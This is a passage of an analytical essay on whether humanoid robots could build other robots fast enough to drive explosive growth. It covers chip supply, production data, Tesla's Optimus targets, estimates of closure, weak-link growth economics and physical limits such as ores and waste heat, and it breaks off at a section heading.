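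Terafab also depends on the companies it is meant to supplement. Intel joined in April and plans to provide its 14A manufacturing process, according to the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua's *Ілон Маск будує гігантську фабрику чипів*. In October Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC. He later denied that TSMC would run the plant, though Origo reports that he didn't rule out leasing space to the company. An experienced partner could save Terafab years of learning how to get good yields. Power could also cause delays. Jalopnik reports that the plant will use natural gas generators, and Musk himself gave gas turbines as an example of a shortage.

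Tesla can build Optimus robots without waiting for Terafab. Musk said in November 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make AI5, Tesla's next chip for cars and robots, and that high-volume production would be possible only in 2027. His companies intend to keep buying chips from outside suppliers, so in the near term the number of robots depends on how much capacity Tesla can get in other companies' fabs.

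### Robots and data centres want the same chips

Tesla will have to compete for that space with companies that build data centres. A billion humanoids, each with chips that used 100 watts, would need 100 gigawatts of chips. That is the world's entire output for five years, at Musk's estimate of the present rate. The comparison is rough, because a robot can use an older type of chip that costs less per watt and needs less of the scarcest equipment. A million robots would need only 0.1 gigawatts, or about two days of output.

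Robots would have to compete for chips within Musk's own plans too. He expects 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips a year to stay on Earth, for data centres as well as cars and robots, and most of the eventual terawatt to go into space. For now, a chip can probably earn more in a data centre than in a robot that still needs a supervisor. Chips in data centres can also train the AI that might make the supervisor unnecessary, so a company short of chips could reasonably use them there first, to make robots useful sooner, and delay building the robots.

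## How much of the robot loop exists today?

People still do most of the work of building humanoids, yet the number of humanoids is growing quickly. Denain and Rivière, whose study Epoch AI published in April 2026, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. That is faster than the one-year doubling time that Binder and Forethought calculate for an industry with no human workers. A steep rise in the number of robots is weak evidence that robots are building robots, because companies can achieve the same growth by hiring people and opening factories.

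### How many robots does the world make?

Denain and Rivière collected production figures for five kinds of robot and fitted a trend to each for 2022 to 2025.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

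They call the humanoid trend anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work. If the trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure they consider very speculative. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more because customers use these robots for inspection and security.

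The humanoid trend seems to have held up in 2026. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports Chinese shipments of about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 and forecasts 62,500 in 2026, which would mean doubling every seven months. Its 2025 figure for China alone is higher than Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world, so the two sources probably count different machines.

The number of humanoids depends heavily on whether small models count. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the Chinese maker UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole world in 2025. Only 921 were full-size, 20 times as many as a year earlier, which implies about 45 then. The other 94% were smaller models that are probably no use for most factory work, so they add to N without bringing robots much closer to building robots.

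Individual production lines can grow faster still. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm PrimeBOT went from assembling 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days, a doubling every eight days. It also reports that PrimeBOT made its second 5,000 robots in two weeks. That is about 357 a day, more than the stated capacity, so either the line had expanded again or the figures measure different things. A new line grows quickly while workers learn the job and managers fill empty stations, then levels off, as in the S-curve that Musk expects for Optimus.

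### What would a rush to build humanoids run into?

Denain and Rivière also ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand was almost unlimited. They compare this scenario with past emergencies. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once the war effort began. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

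The estimate for humanoids starts from a shock at the end of 2027, with production at 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Three years of wartime acceleration would bring it to between 10 and 30 million a year. The weak point is the assumption that the boost seen in slow-growing products would also apply to fast-growing ones, which may have less slack. American tank production is the only case that was already growing about as fast as humanoid production, at 2.57-fold a year, and its annual growth factor rose 1.7-fold. The same boost would give about 17 million humanoids a year, near the middle of the range.

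They then check whether factories and parts could keep up, and get lower numbers. A robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine if the builders hurry. In most Western countries it takes more than two years, although an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need roughly 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

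Staffing those plants looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines, based on battery and car factories. The one humanoid plant in their data, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, suggests a higher figure. Agility plans a staff of 500 there, and at that density 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people. Large factories should need fewer people per robot than a small one, but nobody has run a large humanoid factory yet, so how many fewer is unknown.

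Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, far more than robots could use. The scarcest are reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the torque a joint needs. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers, in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind a year and 2 million of the second, and either limit gives

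3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This assumes that every such reducer goes into a humanoid, so the real limit is lower. The supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and the supply of a kind of precision screw would be enough for 1.5 million. If makers follow Tesla towards more dexterous hands with many more actuators, each robot could need three times as many reducers, and the same supply would then be enough for only about 170,000 robots.

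Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and to grow 10 to 30 times if demand surges. Taking factories and reducers together, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" after a shock in late 2027. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simpler hands.

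Reaching the "clearly achievable" range from 200,000 a year means doubling production every 9 to 12 months, so even a rush would be slower than the growth of the past few years. These forecasts assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers do the work. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots, and the notes accompanying the study give only their first thoughts on where it might begin. They say robots could help by making robots and their components, building factories faster and collecting training data. They expect this to start after companies have put many capable robots to work, and to shorten the later part of their timeline. Their range is therefore a useful baseline, because if production in 2030 were far above it, robot labour would be one possible reason.

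### Tesla's targets and what became of them

Musk's claims about recursion are mostly about Optimus, so it matters how many Optimus robots there are. Tesla doesn't publish the number.

| When | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Low production in 2025 for Tesla's own factories, high production in 2026 for other companies | Production on high-volume lines began in 2026, with no deliveries to other companies yet |
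| January 2025 | Several thousand robots in 2025, doing useful things by the end of the year | No published count |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week about a year later | Early production, no published count |
| December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale around the last quarter of 2027 | Still to come |

*Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the earliest of these targets. The second comes from a January 2025 investor call, transcribed in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025). Musk said that Tesla's internal plan was for about 10,000 robots that year. He said it would probably miss this target, but he was confident of several thousand. He hoped to increase production tenfold, or perhaps fivefold, every year after that. Starting from 5,000 robots a year, fivefold annual growth would reach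 his figure of 100 million a year in a little over six years.

Tesla can't have made several thousand finished Optimus robots in 2025. In an update on 21 October 2026, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), the company said that production had started on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, and called the robots made there "the first production-quality bots we've built". Any earlier robots must therefore have been prototypes. Musk also said in November 2025 that there were no useful humanoids yet, ten months after he promised that thousands would soon be doing useful things.

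The October update contains no production target. Tesla describes the Fremont line as an "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The figure of 20,000 a week comes from Musk, and reports differ on how firm it was. ETV Bharat reports it as an aim for the end of 2027. Tesla Mag's *Optimus : en production à Fremont, premières livraisons vers fin 2027*, which is based on the call, reports Musk's warning that reaching that rate would take at least a year and perhaps a little longer. He expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027.

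Twenty thousand a week is about a million a year. Tesla alone would then be making two thirds of the low end of Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" range for the whole world, three years before the date they give. It would also need twice as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes, if Optimus used as many as the robot in their parts list. Tesla designs its own actuators, so it may not have to compete for existing reducers, but it would have to build the capacity to make its own just as quickly. If Tesla were making 100 robots a week in October 2026, reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027 would take nearly eight doublings, or one every eight weeks. PrimeBOT doubled faster, but for only five weeks, and reached fewer than 2,000 robots a week.

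Musk has given reasons to expect delays. On the October call he said Optimus has to run safely for long periods without frequent repairs, and that engineers still need to improve the design before it can. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December he said making the robot at scale is much harder than building prototypes. He also spoke of making parts that last a long time without an engineer at hand, according to Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor*. Reliability matters even more for the loop than for customers, because the number of robots grows only if each robot builds more than one other before it wears out.

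Tesla is also preparing a second, larger Optimus plant in Texas. *На заводе по выпуску роботов Tesla Optimus устанавливают гигантские прессы Giga Press* (2026) reports that workers there were building foundations for four giant casting presses in November 2026, and puts the plant's size at about 650,000 square metres. Tesla wants the plant to make 10 million robots a year in the long run. At the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume, which is close to that of a car factory, a plant of this size would make about 630,000 a year. Humanoids are smaller than cars, so Tesla could probably fit in more production lines, but it would need about 16 times that output to reach 10 million.

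*Tesla Aktie*, a German preview of the December meeting, points out that these capacities of one million and ten million come with no figure for robots built or delivered. It also asks how many robots work in Tesla's own plants and what they achieve there. The answers would be better evidence about the loop than a production target.

### Forty years of robots making robots

Robots were helping to make robots long before Optimus. In the early 1980s Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots, opened a plant near Mount Fuji where robots and automatic machine tools made parts for new robots at night with hardly anyone present. The arms Fanuc makes today are better and cheaper, and they still help make their successors. Yet this has not led to runaway growth, as world production of robotic arms takes about eight years to double.

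One reason is that almost all new arms are put to work making things other than robots. In the earlier formula for growth, sg − δ, s is the share of the robots' work that goes into making robots. If arms last 12 years and production has grown at its recent rate, about 4 million are at work today. Suppose 10,000 of them make arms. Then s is about a quarter of one per cent, and each of those 10,000 helps to make 57 new arms a year. If a tenth of all arms made arms at the same rate, they would produce more than 20 million a year, but nobody would buy that many. The 10,000 is a guess, but the result would be similar with 5,000 or 50,000. The number of arms therefore grows only as fast as demand from carmakers and electronics firms.

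Another reason is that an arm is hard to reassign. Epoch AI gives the example of a Fanuc arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, in a setting that engineers arranged for that task. To make it build other arms, someone would have to move it, fit a different tool and write a new program. Musk can fairly reply that Optimus is supposed to remove both obstacles. A robot that could do most manual jobs would have far more buyers than a welding arm, and its owner could install new software to switch it from packing boxes to building robots. Fanuc's history shows that robots on a robot production line are not enough to start recursive growth, but it doesn't refute the idea.

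Fanuc also buys steel, castings and electronics from firms that employ people, so its robots supply only part of what a new robot needs. If labour and materials cost the same as before, even a factory with no workers reduces the cost of a robot only by the wages it saves.

Production of robot arms can also speed up for ordinary reasons, as Denain and Rivière note it did in the 2010s, when China's factories expanded. It may be speeding up again. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, cites official Chinese figures of 635,056 industrial robots produced in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5% more than a year earlier. At that rate, production would double every 2.8 years. But the seven-month total is higher than Denain and Rivière's figure for arms worldwide in all of 2025, so the Chinese statistics must include other machines.

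### Humanoids on humanoid production lines

Figure announced the most explicit plan for a humanoid loop. In *BotQ*, its 2025 description of its new factory, the company said its humanoids would help build other humanoids "this year" by assembling key components and carrying materials between stations. The factory's first line could make up to 12,000 robots a year.

By April 2026 Figure had delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots from the plant. It said it had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It described more than 150 workstations and over 50 inspection points but didn't mention any humanoids working on the line. It said the finished robots go to research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. Some may also work in the factory, but Figure would have had good reason to say so, because it had promised that robots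 would build robots.

Figure had demonstrated a speed of one robot an hour, but had not necessarily sustained it. By November the plant had made 1,000 robots, according to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*. That is about 650 more than six months earlier, or 25 a week, which would take only 25 hours at the demonstrated speed. The weekly average would be higher if Figure passed 1,000 well before the article appeared.

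More familiar kinds of automation have clearly helped Figure. According to its 2025 description, parts that used to take over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now take under 20 seconds in a steel mould. A dispenser greases the gearboxes more precisely than a person with a grease gun, and a robot picks up, scans and tests battery cells much faster than a person could. None of this needs a humanoid, and it makes each robot quicker to build, but people still have to design and make the moulds and machines.

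UBTech has gone further in putting its own robots to work. Its plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, started production on 12 September 2026 and can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year. Gasgoo reports that UBTech's robots there do unstacking, palletising, loading and transport, alongside human operators. That is a narrower role than UBTech suggests when it says it "fully realises" a model of robots building robots, as Kanchwala reports. For final assembly, UBTech uses collaborative arms, rotating workbenches and power-assist manipulators, which take the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place.

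UBTech's robots carry parts to the people and simpler machines that put them together. Without the robots, someone else would have to do this work, but a few people with forklifts could probably take over within days, and the plant would make about as many humanoids as before. UBTech has not said what share of the labour its robots do.

The line's stated speed suggests that labour may not limit its output. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift each working day for a year. Running day and night, the line could make over 50,000 a year if parts and buyers were available. That would be about four times the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume. At that rate per square foot, Tesla's Texas plant could make about 2.4 million robots a year, a quarter of its target.

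Foxconn and Nvidia plan to use humanoids at a Foxconn plant in Houston that builds AI servers. If the plan works, robots will help build the computers that train robot software, which is a longer loop than robots assembling robots. Fitting cables and boards into servers would also test dexterity better than moving boxes does. But because the humanoids would be making servers, their work would not increase closure in final robot assembly.

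### An estimate of closure

Closure in the growth formula has to be a share of cost. We can roughly estimate how much of a humanoid's cost is labour in the final plant from RoboFab's plan. Five hundred people would work about a million hours a year. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year, though Denain and Rivière think 6,000 is more realistic, so each robot would take 100 to 170 hours. At $30 an hour, labour would cost $3,000 to $5,000 per robot, or 10–17% of the $30,000 that Binder assumes a humanoid costs.

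Musk guessed that the third Optimus could take over 10–20% of the human work in a Gigafactory, which on these figures would give a closure of about 1–3%. Carrying materials at Liuzhou could plausibly come to a similar share, and Figure's own plant may be close to zero. Under the earlier formula, a closure of 3% would give 11.5 times as many robots after ten years, compared with 11 times if robots did nothing to help and 22,000 times with full closure.

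This calculation is crude. The percentage would be higher for a plant that made more of its own parts and lower for a humanoid as expensive as UBTech's, since Gasgoo's figures imply revenue of about 640,000 yuan per full-size robot. But no reasonable change to these numbers would bring closure near two thirds, the level at which learning could make growth hyperbolic.

If every machine counts as a robot, the loop has existed since people first used machine tools to make machine tools. A defender of Musk could argue for this broad definition, because counting only humanoids leaves out the arms, moulding machines and automatic vehicles in these factories, as well as the machine tools that cut the gears. Closure is then roughly the share of production costs that goes to machines and buildings instead of labour, which economists often put at about 40%, and the formula gives 26 times as many robots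 after ten years. But economies with this loop have grown by a few per cent a year, because a growing workforce and better technology had to supply the rest.

This also explains how humanoid production can double every six or seven months with almost no closure. The outside inputs are growing too, as companies hire workers, qualify suppliers and spend investors' money on new factories. Humanoid production still uses such a tiny share of the world's workers and materials that it can take more without running short. This growth slows once the industry strains its suppliers, and the limit on reducers suggests that this could happen somewhere below 500,000 robots a year unless suppliers expand.

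Musk told Patel and Collison that a small number of robots would be enough to close the loop. He may be right about final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 people. If robots could do every job in those plants, and each did as much in a day as one worker on a single shift, replacing all those people would take about 1% of one year's output, or 8% at RoboFab's level of staffing. That daily output is within the range for UBTech's Walker S2 on the few tasks it can do. The main obstacle is therefore the jobs robots can't yet do, rather than the number of robots needed.

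Even then, robots would have taken over only the labour in the final plant, which is 10–17% of the cost. Most of the rest goes to suppliers. Musk said in December that Tesla had itself designed nearly all the manufacturing equipment for Optimus, according to Sina's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). A second factory therefore needs a second set of custom machines as well as more assembly workers, and robots would have to build those machines too before the loop could close.

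Humanoids have started to do some of the kinds of work that suppliers need. At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel bearings for cars, 15 humanoids from the Chinese firm Leju load parts at 15 workstations, City News Service reports. Reducer factories have similar machines to load, so robots like these could help make reducers, the part in shortest supply. But the Leju robots take 35 to 40 seconds per load, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm. Humanoids in car production are not expected to do wiring, welding or polishing for at least another eight years, according to the same article.

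ZhaoFeng uses humanoids for their flexibility, since many smaller factories switch products too often for a fixed arm to be worth setting up. But a factory that makes millions of identical reducers could load its machines three or four times as fast with fixed arms as with humanoids, so a rush to build humanoids might lead suppliers to buy mostly other kinds of robot.

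## What could hold growth back even if robots can do the work?

Even if robots learned to do nearly every job, many economists would expect growth to speed up only slowly, because of the jobs that machines still couldn't do. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as it did two centuries ago, while machines have made food and clothes far cheaper. Players' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would leave for better-paid work, so a concert now costs much more relative to a shirt. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who explained it in the 1960s.

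Suppose half of all workers make goods, half look after people, and everyone wants goods and care in fixed proportions. If the goods-makers become twice as productive, some of them can move into care, and the economy can supply 33% more of both. The next doubling adds 20% and the one after that 11%. Total output can never more than double, however productive the factories become, because moving nearly everyone into care only about doubles the amount of care.

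Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), and found that automating one task after another can produce steady growth rather than acceleration. The economist Matt Clancy gives a simple example in *The Great Inflection*, his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*. Suppose that every year machines take over 1% of research tasks, which frees 1% of researchers to help with the rest, but discoveries also become 1% harder to make. The two effects cancel out and growth stays the same. For growth to explode, automation has to speed up a great deal or cover every task.

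### Nineteen tasks out of twenty

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. These tasks account for a share s of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

They use σ = 0.3, which is close to the weakest-link case. They estimate that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, so infinitely productive AI would raise output by 19% (they print 18%). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% from another article by Jones, but in that article AI replaces half of all inputs. The results match only because the second calculation implies a lower σ, about 0.2.

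Suppose that people do 20 equally costly tasks, and machines take over 19 of them completely. If the amount of work on the twentieth task stays fixed, as the formula assumes, then at σ = 0.3 output rises by a factor of 3.6, which is less than two doublings. If all the freed workers move to the twentieth task, output rises by a further factor of 20, because it is proportional to the work done on that task when the other 19 are in unlimited supply.

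| Elasticity σ | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 time | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.75 | 8,000 times | 160,000 times |

The top right figure is Binder's 20-fold growth when people still do one task in 20. So Binder and the weak-link economists can get very different answers from the same model, depending on whether they assume a displaced driver can learn the last task. But every increase in the table has a limit. Once the economy reaches that limit, it grows only as fast as people improve at the last task, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

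The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily capital replaces labour, and argue that σ between tasks must be lower still. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share falls like this when computing gets much cheaper but can't easily replace other things.

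These estimates come from an economy in which each machine took over a few tasks. A robot that could learn most jobs would make it easier to redesign work around the tasks it still couldn't do. Binder gives the example of mounting a tool on a robot's arm so the robot doesn't have to grip it. This eliminates the task of gripping, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model assumes a fixed set of tasks.

### How slow is slow?

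Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. In a draft from two months earlier, that gain was 19%.

In their other main case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth could explode, "but slowly".

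The range from 2.5% to infinity shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti underestimate how general AI will be, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity rather than to the pace of automation.

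One of their historical results supports Musk's case. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines that did already automated tasks, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth. Most growth came from giving machines new kinds of work, and a general-purpose robot would take on physical tasks that machines don't yet do.

A working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic's research institute shows how far economists still disagree about AI's effect on growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP then grows by 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

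### Has the acceleration begun?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, a point after which growth keeps accelerating. His answer also depends on how well information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, spending should shift towards computing as computing gets cheaper, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

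More recent figures are mixed. Computers' share of income is falling, and American income per person is still growing at its long-run rate of about 2% a year, both of which count against a singularity. But Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American business at 42% in 2023, up from 33% in 2000. Under Nordhaus's test, a rising capital share points towards a singularity, although higher profits could also cause the rise.

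Such tests can detect an acceleration only after it has reached the national accounts, and there are still far too few humanoids to affect those. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, Binder's employer) argued in its report on explosive growth that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out a change, because growth had sped up before that period.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as about 30% a year. They find it plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, though they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. They consider nine objections and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive, but leave some questions open, including regulation and physical bottlenecks.

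Their main argument is that AI workers would also have new ideas, and that everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling the machines and the AI workers would double output even with today's knowledge, and the extra discoveries would raise it further. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports that in their model growth can be hyperbolic when the exponent on capital is as low as 0.68, because research adds 0.32. This is the earlier condition that f + p must exceed 1, with research in place of learning. The essay objects that 0.32 comes from past human research and would probably fall towards zero as the number of researchers grew. Binder's one-year doubling time doesn't depend on this number, since he assumes no new ideas.

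In the *Asterisk* debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI can do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10–20%. They defined explosive growth as about 20% a year for at least a decade, a lower threshold than the review's.

Besiroglu claimed that AI could raise output tenfold or even a hundredfold even if people still did a quarter of tasks. Under the weak-link formula, if all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, a tenfold increase requires σ = 0.4 and a hundredfold increase requires σ = 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold. That would still be enough for a decade of 20% annual growth if machines took over the other three quarters of tasks within that decade.

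Clancy doubted that this could happen so fast. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as missing training data, licensing rules and experiments that take time, none of which would stop explosive growth by itself. Besiroglu replied that AI could run many experiments in parallel, and that scarce tasks become more profitable to automate. Clancy answered that this incentive had always existed, yet growth had not accelerated.

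### Which jobs would people still do?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including running a kindergarten class, sitting up with a confused dementia patient and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with building factories. Binder argues that the growth of an automated economy doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters or doctors, because robots don't need either.

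Suppose that half of today's spending goes on care that only people can provide, and half on things that machines can make, including more machines. At σ = 0.3, even an unlimited supply of machine-made things would raise total output, as measured by the weak-link formula, by only 35%. Factories could double every year, with robot and steel production growing very rapidly, while measured living standards grew only modestly.

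The models differ on whether making machines requires every task in the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumption, investment and research all draw on a single final product that requires every task, so a new machine tool depends on kindergarten teachers as much as a family's consumption does. In Binder's input-output tables, toolmakers need steel and electricity but no teachers. Binder's version seems closer to the truth for judging whether robots can multiply.

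But weak links can also exist inside the production of capital, where they limit the supply of robots. Jones's slides include ASML's chipmaking machines among their examples. If too few technicians can install these machines, robots will be scarce too. A bottleneck in chip tools could stop growth, while one in childcare would make growth less valuable to people.

### How many doublings are left?

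Growth would face physical limits even with full automation. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and the table gives estimates of how far that could grow before reaching each limit. The metal figures come from the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder calculates how much metal his cheap solar power system would need. The other figures are rough calculations.

| Limit | World power use when reached | Doublings from today |
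|---|---|---|
| Known tin reserves | 480 terawatts | 5 |
| Solar film on a tenth of all land | 600 terawatts | 5 |
| Known copper reserves | 1,100 terawatts | 6 |
| 3°C of warming from waste heat | 5,100 terawatts | 8 |
| Solar film on all land | 6,000 terawatts | 8 |

If output doubled every year, growth would reach all these limits within a decade. If it doubled every two years, which is closer to Binder's estimate for a solar economy at today's costs, reaching them would take 10 to 17 years. More efficient machines would delay this, since each halving of the energy needed per unit of output allows one more doubling of output.

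Waste heat matters because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. The power it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so for small changes

ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (ΔP/P)

where P is the power absorbed and ΔP the heat people add. With an average surface temperature T of 288 kelvin, adding 1% warms the Earth by about 0.7°C. Three degrees therefore takes 4.2%, or 5,100 terawatts. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the true limit may be a doubling or so earlier.

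By the same formula, a 1,000-fold increase in energy use, the low end of the range Forethought considers possible, would cause roughly 10°C of warming. Forethought's estimate of 10 to 13 doublings therefore looks too high for nuclear power or energy beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They are limited by land instead, and would compete with farms and forests well before covering all of it.

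A billion humanoids using 100 watts each would need only 0.1 terawatts, so these limits don't affect Musk's forecast for the next decade, but they do affect his larger claim of an economy 100,000 times the size of today's. Reaching that size would take seventeen doublings, and roughly half of them would have to happen away from Earth unless machines become far more efficient.

### Ores and the 1% argument

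Binder's main reply on raw materials is that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. If mining became ten times as expensive, the economy would need about 9% more inputs for the same output, and a doubling time of one year would lengthen by about a month. If mining became a hundred times as expensive, the doubling time would roughly double.

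This argument is weak because a small share of cost doesn't prove that an input is unimportant. When σ is low, an essential input takes a small share of spending while it is plentiful, but that share grows as the input becomes scarce. Computing takes only 3% of business income, but business could hardly continue without it. The 1% therefore shows that ores are cheap today, and geology will determine how long they stay cheap as demand doubles.

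Binder expects only oil to run truly short, once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would change the climate. His solar design would use up known iodine and caesium reserves by the time the world's power supply had doubled about twice. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and he thinks other designs could do without caesium.

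He is more optimistic about copper than his own figures justify. He writes that copper would start to run short only after solar film covered most of the land. According to his table, the system would exhaust known reserves when the film covered about a fifth of the land, and the larger known resources at a little over a quarter. However, reserves grow when prices rise and companies look for more, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables.

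His figures also count only the materials in the system at one moment, although the film is supposed to last only a year. If the system doubled every year and nobody recycled anything, the total ever used would be about twice the amount in service. The system would then reach each limit one doubling sooner, so recycling would matter less during rapid growth than after it ended.

Besiroglu suggests three tests for the claim that a resource will stop growth. The economy must need the resource, there must be no good substitute even with advanced technology, and it must be impossible to increase the supply, say, tenfold even with great effort. Copper probably fails the second test. The tenfold threshold in the third test is too low for exponential growth, because a tenfold increase in supply allows only 3.3 doublings.

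### Would anyone want so much?

Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or about five and a half years at the 20-month doubling time he gives for an economy that reinvests half its output. A lack of demand for ordinary goods is therefore unlikely to stop the early doublings, as long as the people who want those goods can pay for them. They may not be able to if robots have replaced most paid work.

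The Foundation for American Innovation's essay raises the related objection that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the new factories would stand empty. This is a danger for investors who expect to sell to consumers. It is less of one for a government that wants weapons, or a company that wants computing power for itself, since neither needs to sell the output to households.

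In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that even if people preferred some services to come from other people, the output of every other good would still double every year. He accepts that people might pay extra for human teachers and therapists, which would affect the share of total income that goes to workers. He also notes that for 200 years people have mostly moved the other way, from local tailors and musicians to factory-made clothes and recordings.

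Cunningham treats slow adoption in a similar way. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has more than doubled. In the long run, actual output grows as fast as potential output but lags it by about four and a half years.

This works only because he assumes that the number of AI workers doubles every year regardless of how quickly anyone uses them. In a robot loop, taking years to put new robots to use lowers the growth rate itself, like the delay L in the earlier formula. Binder's claim that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion has the same weakness.

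People might also take some of the gains as free time. Jones says that "As we get richer, we naturally work less", and thinks this is a good thing. Shorter hours would not slow the robots in a fully automated economy, but they would matter if people still had to do some of the work. In the example with one remaining task out of 20, halving everyone's hours would lower the ceiling from 20 times today's output to ten times, a loss of one doubling. Growth would slow more if people consumed most of what the robots made instead of reinvesting it.

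### Regulation and restraint

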